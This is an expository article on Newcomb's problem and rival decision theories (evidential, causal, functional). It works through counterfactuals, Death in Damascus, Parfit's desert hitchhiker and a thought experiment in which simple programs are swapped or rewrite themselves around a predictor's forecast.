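# Whether an agent's predicted behaviour can be held fixed when its design changes in decision-theory puzzles

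## Newcomb's problem and three different what-if questions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Some of its hardest cases involve a predictor, a person or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. To weigh the options in such a case, or to compare two kinds of agent that might face it, we have to say whether the prediction would have changed if the agent had chosen differently or been a different kind of agent. Philosophers still disagree about the answer.

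### The boxes and the averages

An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time earlier a predictor forecast the choice, put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents. The agent knows all of this, and knows too that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results:

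| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The phrase "right 99% of the time" needs some care. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor simply forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules this out by requiring the same accuracy, R, for people who take one box and for people who take two. With R at 0.99 the average takings are:

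- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For other values of R, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxers average more whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. The dispute is about what an agent who is about to choose should conclude from these averages, and by Neal's count it has gone on for fifty-seven years without a consensus.

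### Two ways to do the sum

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent rates each act by the outcome it should expect on the supposition that it performs that act. Write s for a state of the opaque box (full or empty), a for an act, and u(a, s) for the payoff when the two combine. The evidential value of an act is then

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act. For an agent who trusts the 99% figure, this sum reproduces the averages above, $990,000 against $11,000, and the agent takes one box.

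The match holds only if the agent knows nothing else that bears on whether the predictor got this particular case right. Neal shows how that can fail with a story from Viger, Hefer and Viger. A contestant learns that the predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so the 99% figure no longer gives her chance of finding a million if she one-boxes.

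Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects and to hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. The act does not cause the prediction, so the probability of a full box, call it p, has to be the same in both sums:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. This calculation expresses in numbers the argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains.

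An agent who follows CDT and expects the predictor to have foreseen this might set p at 0.01. The expected payoffs are then $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxers do average $11,000, but actual one-boxers average $990,000. The $10,000 is what two-boxers would have received, on average, if they had left the $1,000 behind and the contents of the opaque box had stayed the same.

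The standard way to build such what-ifs is the intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes how it works. A modeller writes one equation for each variable, stating how its causes determine it. To intervene on a variable, the modeller deletes its equation, replaces the variable with a chosen constant in the other equations, and recomputes whatever depends on it. Anna Salamon gives an example in *Decision theory* (2009), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The season affects whether the day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. To find out how many would have gone last Wednesday had it been sunny, one sets the weather to "sunny", leaves the season and the day unchanged, and recomputes the number of beachgoers. By contrast, learning that Wednesday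 was in fact sunny would also give some evidence about the season.

CDT treats the act in Newcomb's problem as Salamon treats the weather. It intervenes on the act and leaves the prediction unchanged, because the prediction is upstream of the act. EDT treats the act as evidence about the prediction. Pearl's procedure works for any variable in the model, but it doesn't specify which one should represent "choosing otherwise". Salamon found at least three candidates: the agent's act, the physical "innards" that produce the act, and the output of the algorithm that the agent embodies.

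### One program, three what-ifs

The candidates are easiest to tell apart when the agent is a computer program. A program here means a particular piece of code, and a deterministic program has exactly one output for each input. A program's decision function is the mapping from inputs to choices that it computes. Differently written programs can compute the same function, just as two calculators of different makes both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 in an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A policy is a complete rule stating what the agent does after each possible observation. In the standard problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. The two differ in variants where, for example, both boxes are transparent.

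Now take a program of two lines and call it TwoBox:

    read the description of the problem
    output "take both boxes"

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the predictor is perfect. It reads the code, sees what the second line does, and leaves the opaque box empty. TwoBox then runs and collects $1,000. We can now ask what would have happened otherwise.

**The act question.** What if the act had been different but the program and the prediction had stayed the same? The opaque box is empty, so taking it alone would bring $0. CDT relies on this what-if. Yudkowsky and Soares object to it with the example of Carl, an imaginary causal decision theorist who has just walked away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. Asked how he would have fared with one box, Carl replies that he would have left with nothing, which describes a case in which a predictor that never errs has erred. The what-if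 is odder still for TwoBox, whose second line outputs "take both boxes" on this input. For the machine to take only one, either that line must return something it does not return, or a fault must occur between the output and the arm that reaches for the boxes. Faults do happen, but an act caused by one is not the program's choice.

The **output question** is what would have happened if this same program had returned a different output, and accurate predictions of it had differed too. The predictor would have read the code correctly and found "take one box", so the box would be full and the agent would get $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares base functional decision theory (FDT) on this question, which they explicitly distinguish from what would happen if the agent used a different decision process.

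Nothing could make the supposition true. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) expresses the problem in symbols, with the agent asking what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b. Given the text of TwoBox and the input, the output follows as surely as 7336 follows from the sum, and it would be the same even if the past or the laws of physics were different. Philosophers call a what-if with a logically impossible starting point a counterpossible. Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) argues that one can reason about an incoherent world only so far before running into a contradiction.

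Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. They defend the theory by noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. That comparison is persuasive for a program so long that nobody can tell what it will return without running it, but it helps much less with TwoBox, whose output is obvious to anyone who reads the second line.

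However, impossibility alone does not favour CDT. If the act must be the output of TwoBox on this input, the act question also requires the program to do something it cannot do. The difference is that the act question holds the prediction fixed, while the output question changes it to match the new output. Neither question requires anyone to believe that the imagined case could occur. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to rate its options and then throws away.

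The **replacement question** is what would have happened if another program had stood in TwoBox's place. Suppose OneBox has the same first line as TwoBox and a second line that outputs "take the opaque box". This replacement is possible, because OneBox exists and anyone can run it on the same input. It will take one box every time. But running OneBox only shows us what OneBox does, not what TwoBox could have done.

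The output question and the replacement question can both end with a full box, but they have different answers in some other games. Suppose two distant copies of one program, unable to affect each other, play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Replacing the program on one machine leaves the other copy unchanged, but if the shared program returned a different output, both machines would change. Salamon draws this contrast between an agent that considers what would happen if its own circuitry were different and one that considers what would happen if its algorithm's output were different. Both take one box in her version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor scans the agent, but only the second cooperates with a distant copy that has never scanned it.

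### What the prediction is about

The description of Newcomb's problem does not settle whether OneBox would have found the million. Suppose the predictor writes its forecast on a card. It might write "TwoBox, given this problem, will take both boxes" or "Whoever stands before the boxes at noon will take both." As long as TwoBox is the program that turns up, both forecasts are correct, and either one leads the predictor to leave the million out of the box.

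If OneBox is put in the room instead, the card about TwoBox is still true. The box is empty because TwoBox would have taken both boxes, so OneBox leaves with nothing. The other card, about whoever arrives, is now false. A predictor that is reliable about whoever arrives would have written something else and filled the box, and OneBox would leave with $1,000,000. For that to happen, the forecast must change with the swap, for instance because the predictor examines the machine after the new program is installed.

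| What-if, starting from TwoBox and a perfect predictor | Opaque box | Takings | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act differs, program and prediction stay | Empty | $0 | Not as the program's own output |
| Same program returns "take one box" | Full | $1,000,000 | No |
| OneBox replaces TwoBox, forecast names TwoBox | Empty | $0 | Yes |
| OneBox replaces TwoBox, forecast concerns whoever arrives | Full | $1,000,000 | Yes |

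Sjölander builds this choice into his model of the problem. He represents the agent's decision theory as a separate variable from the act and asks whether an arrow runs from it to the prediction. If one does, the predictor can adapt when someone changes how the agent decides, and its forecasts may remain accurate. Otherwise its forecasts may become inaccurate, because it cannot adapt to the change.

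Which of these is right depends on how the predictor works. Neal describes predictors that sort people into categories and go by how each category usually chooses. If one philosophy student started deciding differently, a predictor that relied only on the category "philosophy student" would make the same forecast as before. A predictor that simulates each participant's thoughts would detect the change if it happened before the predictor examined the student. Both predictors could be right equally often. An accuracy figure measures only how well forecasts matched the choices of the agents who actually took part, so it can't be used to infer what would have happened to a substitute.

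The distinction also matters for an alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected. Since the output question supposes something impossible, an agent might instead consider other decision functions, ask how well it would do with each, and then act as the best of them would. They reply that this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor forecasts the function the agent really uses, so to get a different forecast the agent must imagine that function behaving like another one, which is also impossible. The reply works if the forecast is about that particular function. If the predictor examines whichever agent arrives, swapping the function before the examination changes the forecast without supposing anything impossible, but it does so by changing who faces the boxes.

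### Guiding a choice and comparing agents

Decision theorists disagree about which of these questions should guide an agent's choice and which should be used to compare kinds of agent. Causal decision theorists use the act question to guide choice, and functional decision theorists use the output question. Evidential decision theorists ask only what each act would indicate, so they don't need to work out what would have happened. However, they rely on P(s | a), which causes a problem for a program like TwoBox. If the program knows its own code, it gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the standard definition of P(s | a) divides by zero for that act.

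Comparing agents is a separate task because, as Sjölander points out, the sums in EDT and CDT rate acts, not the theories that recommend them. To test the theories, he asks how a population would fare if a policy-maker could set everyone's decision theory, which is a form of the replacement question. A causal decision theorist can admit that one-boxers would do better on such a test and still deny that an agent already standing before the boxes has any reason to leave $1,000 behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory can even allow that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, although the act of one-boxing is irrational.

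So the gap between $990,000 and $11,000 does not decide the matter by itself. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the two-boxers' view with two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Blonde people get a million for pressing "blonde", and dark-haired people get a thousand for pressing "dark". Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" leaves rich, but telling a dark-haired person to press it would be bad advice, because that person never had a chance at the million. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is like this. They argue that even if agents have no say in which decision procedure they run, it does not follow that they have no say in which act they output, and the predictor responds only to the act it foresees.

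## Keeping the prediction fixed while the choice varies, 1969 to 1981

The act question, which varies the choice and holds the forecast fixed, goes back to the first paper on Newcomb's problem, published by Nozick in 1969. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between two principles of choice that usually agree. The principle of expected utility, as then formulated, is the rule that EDT follows. Under the dominance principle, an agent should choose an act that turns out better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's paradox*, Nozick wrote that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over which boxes to take, and that many on each side think the others are just being silly.

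### Two ways to draw the table

The dominance argument lists the payoffs according to what the opaque box contains:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either column. The argument needs no probabilities, so the predictor's record makes no difference to it. But one can also sort the same four payoffs by whether the forecast is right, as Nozick pointed out:

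| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

When the columns show whether the forecast is right, neither row is better in every column, so the dominance principle doesn't apply. If the agent is 99% confident that the forecast is right whichever act she performs, the average payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A two-boxer therefore has to explain why the columns should show the contents of the box instead of the accuracy of the forecast.

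Nozick thought it too strict to allow dominance reasoning only where the acts make no difference to how probable each state is. That rule would forbid columns headed "full" and "empty", because a full box is far more probable given one-boxing. He imagined people whose choice of career would be evidence that they had inherited a disease. Choosing another career would not rid them of it, so it seems absurd to give up the career they prefer. In such a case, only the act's influence on the state matters, and the agent's act does not influence what is already in the box. Nozick suggested in a note that, for some problems, perhaps only influence backwards in time could justify setting dominance aside.

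### Why the contents stay put

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, built a decision theory on this idea. They begin with the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the resulting formula as

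U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × V(o),

where a □→ o abbreviates the counterfactual, P is the agent's degree of belief in it, and V(o) is how much she values the outcome. EDT has P(o | a) in the same place.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent is equally confident that the opaque box would be full if she took both boxes and that it would be full if she took only the opaque one. The formula therefore gives two-boxing a $1,000 advantage, as CDT does.

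The philosopher David Lewis reached the same result in 1981 using what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. The agent evaluates an act by averaging how good it would be under each hypothesis, weighted by her confidence in that hypothesis. Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, one in which the box is full whatever she takes and one in which it is empty whatever she takes. Her choice does not affect which is true.

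Two considerations support holding the prediction fixed when we read "if I took only one box". The first is about control. On Gallow's account, an agent controls whether something happens only if her choice influences whether it happens, and causal decision theorists want her to ignore whatever she doesn't control. The second is about ordinary speech. Lewis noticed that we readily say of a match that if nobody had struck it, it wouldn't have lit, but we need a special context before we will say that if it hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it. The latter is a backtracking counterfactual, in which a different present implies a different past. Lewis regarded counterfactuals as vague, but he thought the standard way of making them precise excludes backtracking. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) describes two-boxers as people persuaded by normal counterfactuals and unmoved by backtracking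 ones.

The case for holding the prediction fixed depends more on what the agent can control than on how people ordinarily use counterfactuals. Brian Skyrms, another founder of CDT, stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence, even where everyday ones would not. This avoids arguments about English grammar, but a critic can still ask why counterfactuals defined this way should guide a choice.

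The stipulation also has an odd consequence, which *Two-boxing is irrational* points out. An undecided agent who trusts the predictor completely is inclined to accept both "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" and "if I were to take both, I would get just a thousand". According to Gibbard and Harper, one of these must be false even if the predictor never errs. If she is going to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty and taking it alone would get her nothing. If she is going to take one, the box is full and taking both would get her $1,001,000. She knows that the false sentence is the one about the act she won't perform, but she can't yet tell which one that is.

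### Letting the forecast follow the choice

Backtracking sometimes sounds natural. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example about a man obsessive about sleeping a full eight hours. He went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. If he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Most people would accept that without supposing that getting up early changes when he went to bed.

Newcomb's problem seems to allow the same reading. Gallow imagines someone who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can hear a true claim in "if you had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have got the million", and also in "if you had one-boxed, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing and you would have got nothing".

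A common way to make sense of this is to treat a counterfactual as a claim about the nearest possible world, the one most like ours in which the supposition holds. Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, applies this method to Newcomb's problem. For Gallow's two-boxer there are two candidates for the nearest world in which she takes one box:

| World | Forecast | Opaque box | Takings | What it shares with the actual world |
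|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: she takes both | Two-boxing | Empty | $1,000 | |
| She takes one, same forecast | Two-boxing | Empty | $0 | The past up to her choice |
| She takes one, accurate forecast | One-boxing | Full | $1,000,000 | The predictor's being right |

Fourny notes that Lewis measured the closeness of two worlds by how much of space and time they share. By that measure, the world with the same forecast is nearer, because it differs from ours only from the moment the agent chooses. This leaves aside determinism, under which a different choice requires a different past or a broken law of nature. One-boxers who backtrack give more weight to the predictor's accuracy and accept a past in which someone put a million in the box. Fourny considers both approaches equally rational and traces them to different ideas of free choice. Two-boxers take a free choice to be independent of the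 past, while one-boxers require only that the agent could have acted otherwise and that the forecast would then have been right too.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, gave the best-known early defence of the backtracking reading. According to thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, Horgan accepted Lewis's view that counterfactuals are vague and that some contexts call for backtracking, and argued that Newcomb's problem is such a context. His reason was that the agent has what he called act-independent knowledge. She knows, without any evidence about which act she will choose, that her act will very probably match the forecast. When she chooses, she can therefore give very little weight to scenarios in which the forecast fails.

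Horgan later restated the dispute in terms of what lies within an agent's power, using a perfect predictor. A two-boxer reasons that if the box is full, she has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or nothing. Taking both boxes brings the better outcome in either case. A one-boxer reasons that she has no power to make the forecast false, so she has the power to get only $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. The disagreement over Nozick's two tables thus becomes a disagreement about the word "power". In the end, Horgan could not show that one-boxing is the only rational choice, and he called the conflict a "deep antinomy of practical reason".

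The blogger thiagovscoelho denies that anyone could have act-independent knowledge of this sort. He argues that to know an act will match a forecast, one must know either both of them or a mechanism that links them. In his view, a mechanism that bypasses the agent's deliberation leaves her no decision to make, but if her deliberation is free to settle the matter, she can't be sure beforehand that the forecast will match. His conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who has seen two calculators agree a thousand times can know that they will agree on the next sum without knowing the answer. An agent could trust a predictor that forecasts her deliberation for the same reason, and she would still have to deliberate.

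John Martin Fischer proposed that two-boxers could avoid the issue by granting the backtracking counterfactuals and relying on dominance anyway. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this doesn't work and defends the usual view that one-boxing seems rational if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and that the dominance argument succeeds if it does not. Since competent speakers accept both readings of the counterfactuals, usage is unlikely to settle which one an agent should rely on.

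### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue more bluntly that they have their millions and two-boxers have their thousands. Lewis replied that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there were no millions to be had by the time they chose. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the irrational act doesn't cause the reward. James Joyce later made a similar point by comparing the options open to each group. One-boxers could get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and two-boxers could get $1,000 or nothing.

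Lewis then asked whether one-boxers could at least agree that a good enough predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. He decided, with regret, that they could not. Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that he will leave a million just when he foresees a choice that EDT rates as irrational. The agent believes him and trusts his forecasts. Lewis worked through the possibilities:

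- If EDT rates one-boxing as irrational, one-boxers can expect a million and two-boxers only $1,000. EDT then favours one-boxing.
- If EDT rates two-boxing as irrational, two-boxers can expect $1,001,000 and one-boxers nothing. EDT then favours two-boxing.
- If EDT rates the acts as equally good, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they are not equally good.

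Each supposition contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot carry out his plan. Announcing a large reward for an act makes it the act that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. Someone objected in discussion that an agent who follows EDT might be certain she will take both boxes. The probability of a million given one-boxing would then be undefined, which would block the first step. Lewis answered that an agent who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do.

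He called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently hold that their wealth proves a good deal and two-boxers can consistently deny that it proves anything. This conclusion is more modest than his famous reply, "There was no million to be had", suggests. That reply rebuts the charge of foolishness only for someone who already judges an act by what it would have brought with the contents of the box unchanged.

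*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to resolve the dispute by asking what a two-boxer aims for. It can't be the most money, since she expects less than a one-boxer gets. Her aim is to get more than she would if she took one box. The paper argues that an aim of this form justifies an act only if the aim and the agent's beliefs together yield an aim she can state without "would". For example, a businessman might want only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. If he believes the rival would have made $1 million, he acquires the plain aim of making more than $1 million. That aim rules out an easy deal worth $900,000 but gives him no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one.

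A two-boxer who has made up her mind believes that the box is empty, so the corresponding plain aim is to get more than nothing. But she has to admit that if she takes one box, she will get more than nothing, because all her evidence points to a million. Lewis would presumably reject the demand for a plain aim. He says that indicative conditionals ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire") persuade one-boxers and counterfactuals persuade him.

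### Death in Damascus

With the dominance argument, a causal decision theorist can choose without judging how likely the box is to be full. Gibbard and Harper also described a case where no such argument is available. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and the man will die only if he is in the city the book names. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

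Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put numbers on a version in which Death is a perfect predictor. The traveller values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Let q be her confidence that the book says Damascus. Her choice doesn't affect the book, so CDT uses the same q for both acts:

- Staying: (1 − q) × $1,000
- Fleeing: q × $1,000 − $1

Neither act dominates, so which is better depends on q, and q depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. Whichever city she settles on, she has reason to prefer the other. In slides for a 2009 talk, Joyce described the difficulty as a lack of ratifiable options,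 which are options that still look best once the agent supposes she has chosen them.

Lewis's answer about the million doesn't help the traveller who meets Death in Damascus. A two-boxer who finds the box empty can truthfully say that no other choice would have brought her more, but the traveller has to admit, by CDT's own counterfactuals, that she would have lived if she had gone to Aleppo. An agent who reasons this way will miss the chance to save her life every time. EDT avoids the difficulty by letting Death's location vary with the act, so she dies wherever she goes and may as well stay and keep the dollar.

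Joyce's reply is that the traveller shouldn't act on the first sum she does. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes his principle of Full Information, on which an agent should act on her assessments only if they take in all the free and relevant evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. The result of the sum is itself evidence of this kind. When she finds that fleeing scores $899, she should expect a rational person like herself to lean towards fleeing. That tells her something about Death's book, so she revises q and does the sum again. Provided she adjusts gradually and doesn't leap to certainty, the process settles where the two acts are equally good:

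(1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000 − $1, so q = 0.5005.

At that point both acts are worth $499.50, and further reflection changes nothing. Joyce holds that she may then choose either act. Frank Arntzenius, who reached a similar view, thinks that at this stage CDT determines only what she should believe, not what she should do.

The traveller now has stable beliefs, but her prospects are no better. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she picks a city by some mental process whose odds match her beliefs. Death foresees the result, so she always dies, and a little under half the time she has also paid $1 to travel. They ask why anyone who knew this would pay the dollar.

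### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Arif Ahmed sharpened the problem in 2014 by giving the traveller a way out. In Soares and Levinstein's telling, the journey to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, she goes wherever the coin sends her. Death can foresee whether she will buy but can do no better than chance at predicting how the coin will land. (Nozick had closed off this escape in Newcomb's problem by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone he expects to toss a coin.)

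Without the coin she is certain to die, but for $1 she can buy it and have a 50% chance of survival, which is worth $500 to her. Under CDT, however, she should not buy it. Staying is worth (1 − q) × $1,000 and going to Aleppo is worth q × $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more whatever q is, while the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is. This is still true at equilibrium, where q = 0.5 and staying and going are worth $500 each. The $500 value for staying assumes that Death is equally likely to be in either city regardless of where she is, although she knows that without the coin they will end up in the same city.

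Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, a defence of CDT, replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee everything about the traveller except the coin. Once we fill in an explanation, he argues, it is no longer clear that she should pay, and causal decision theorists may be entitled to accept the unpopular verdict. The blog post *Dicing with death*, which takes its title from Ahmed's article, shows how much depends on the details. If a causal agent's deliberation ends in perfect indecision, something else has to break the tie, and Death may or may not be able to predict that. With a life worth $1,000 and a coin costing $1, the post's average results come to:

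| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. According to the post, CDT does not recommend indecision even in that row. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, a traveller who is undecided between the cities is sure to die, so committing to any definite option looks better to her than remaining undecided. But no commitment is stable either. If she is sure she will stay, Aleppo looks better, and if she is sure she will toss the coin, she would do slightly better to save the dollar and go straight to a city.

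The post concedes that it is awkward if no choice is acceptable under a theory, and suggests that an extra rule might select tossing the coin as the least bad of the unstable options. It also tests the intuition behind Ahmed's case by supposing that the traveller would lose her arms if she tossed the coin. If she is confident that she will toss it, she must think that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival and leave her arms intact.

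Soares and Levinstein have another case that doesn't depend on instability. The traveller can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets her there, she will talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her. Surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death foresees her choice perfectly, so climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. Lewis's reply does apply here. If Death was waiting in a city, the $500 was not available to her, because climbing would have brought her −$1.

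## Changing the agent before or after the prediction, from the 1980s on

Lewis's reply to one-boxers concerns an agent whose boxes are already in front of her. An agent who can change herself before the predictor examines her has an advantage, because the change can cause a different prediction. From the 1980s on, several philosophers argued that this should also affect how we judge the later choice. They held that we should first ask which disposition or commitment does best, then count the acts that follow from it as rational.

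### A promise in the desert

The usual example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver. He has no money with him, so he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He is transparent, meaning that he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, he will gain nothing by paying. If he knows that he won't pay, his promise won't convince her, and she will leave him there.

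Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on the story. Being left in the desert costs the traveller $1,000,000, the reward is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she judges honest promises equally well, the average losses are:

- Travellers who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Travellers who would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Under both CDT and EDT, a traveller who has reached the city should nevertheless keep the money. Under CDT, this is because paying has no good effects. Under EDT, it is because the traveller already knows he has been rescued, so his paying would no longer be evidence about the driver's forecast. The payoffs match a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if she foresees that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. Under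 both theories, the agent should take both boxes there too.

David Gauthier's theory, developed most fully in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), implies that the traveller should pay. According to MacIntosh (2022), philosophers before Gauthier thought an action was rational if and only if it maximised expected utility. That view is plausible when nobody else's choices affect the outcome, but seems less plausible when other people predict what an agent will do and act on their predictions. An agent who always takes the best available act, a "straightforward maximiser", will lose deals with anyone who can predict this.

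In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out Gauthier's alternative, which is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, because the disposition brings the best results an agent can practically get in dealing with them. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser. He added that once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is rational even when another act would bring better results at the time.

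The claim about acquiring the disposition is easier to accept. In Newcomb's problem, as Schwarz points out, the predictor in effect gives a million to anyone he believes has a one-boxing disposition, so an agent gains by acquiring that disposition before the prediction. Gauthier's opponents object to the inference that an act is rational because it comes from a rational disposition.

### Swapping the program at eleven and at one

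Adding times to the example of the two-line programs TwoBox and OneBox makes it easier to see what a change of disposition can achieve. At noon a perfect predictor reads whichever program is in the machine, works out what it will output, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The machine chooses at two o'clock. A programmer can swap the programs at eleven or at one. We assume for now that the predictor does not foresee a swap at one.

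| What the programmer does | Program at noon | Program at two | Opaque box | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves TwoBox alone | TwoBox | TwoBox | Empty | $1,000 |
| Replaces TwoBox with OneBox at eleven | OneBox | OneBox | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Replaces TwoBox with OneBox at one | TwoBox | OneBox | Empty | $0 |
| Replaces OneBox with TwoBox at one | OneBox | TwoBox | Full | $1,001,000 |

The program in the machine at noon determines what is in the opaque box, and the program in the machine at two o'clock determines which boxes it takes. Having OneBox in the machine at noon is worth $1,000,000, and having TwoBox there at two o'clock is worth $1,000, whatever happened at noon.

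The $0 result is also what TwoBox would get under CDT if it acted differently while the forecast stayed the same. This case requires nothing impossible, because a programmer can install OneBox after the predictor has finished, although the agent that gets nothing is then OneBox, not TwoBox.

If the predictor foresees the one o'clock swap, she forecasts the program that will actually choose:

| Swap at one o'clock | Takings if unforeseen | Takings if foreseen |
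|---|---|---|
| TwoBox to OneBox | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| OneBox to TwoBox | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The time of the swap no longer affects the payoff. A machine that runs OneBox at two o'clock gets $1,000,000 and one that runs TwoBox gets $1,000, so no machine can collect $1,001,000 by looking like a one-boxer at noon and changing later.

Whether the predictor can foresee the swap depends partly on who makes it. If a programmer does, the predictor has to study the programmer too, because the machine's code contains no information about the programmer's plans. But a machine that rewrites itself has the instructions for doing so in its code, so a predictor who reads that code at noon and works through everything it will do can foresee the change, unless it depends on chance or on information that arrives later. In effect, the original program and its planned revision form one longer program whose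 final output is the choice at two.

### What CDT advises about rewriting oneself

Now suppose the machine runs CDT and can rewrite its own code. At eleven o'clock the predictor has not yet made its forecast, and rewriting the code will affect it. Under CDT, becoming a one-boxer is worth $1,000,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $1,000, so CDT recommends the change.

By one o'clock the forecast has been made, and rewriting can no longer affect what is in the box. CDT therefore evaluates rewriting the same way as the choice between the boxes, and remaining a two-boxer comes out $1,000 ahead however likely the box is to be full. CDT gives the same advice when the predictor can foresee rewriting, because a change at one o'clock still doesn't cause the noon forecast. In that case, a machine that follows CDT stays as it is and finds an empty box, while a machine whose code leads it to become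 a one-boxer at one o'clock would find the million.

The change at eleven must also be one the machine won't undo. If it only forms a plan to one-box and then consults CDT again at one o'clock, it will drop the plan to get the extra $1,000. A predictor who reads the code at noon will see this and leave the box empty.

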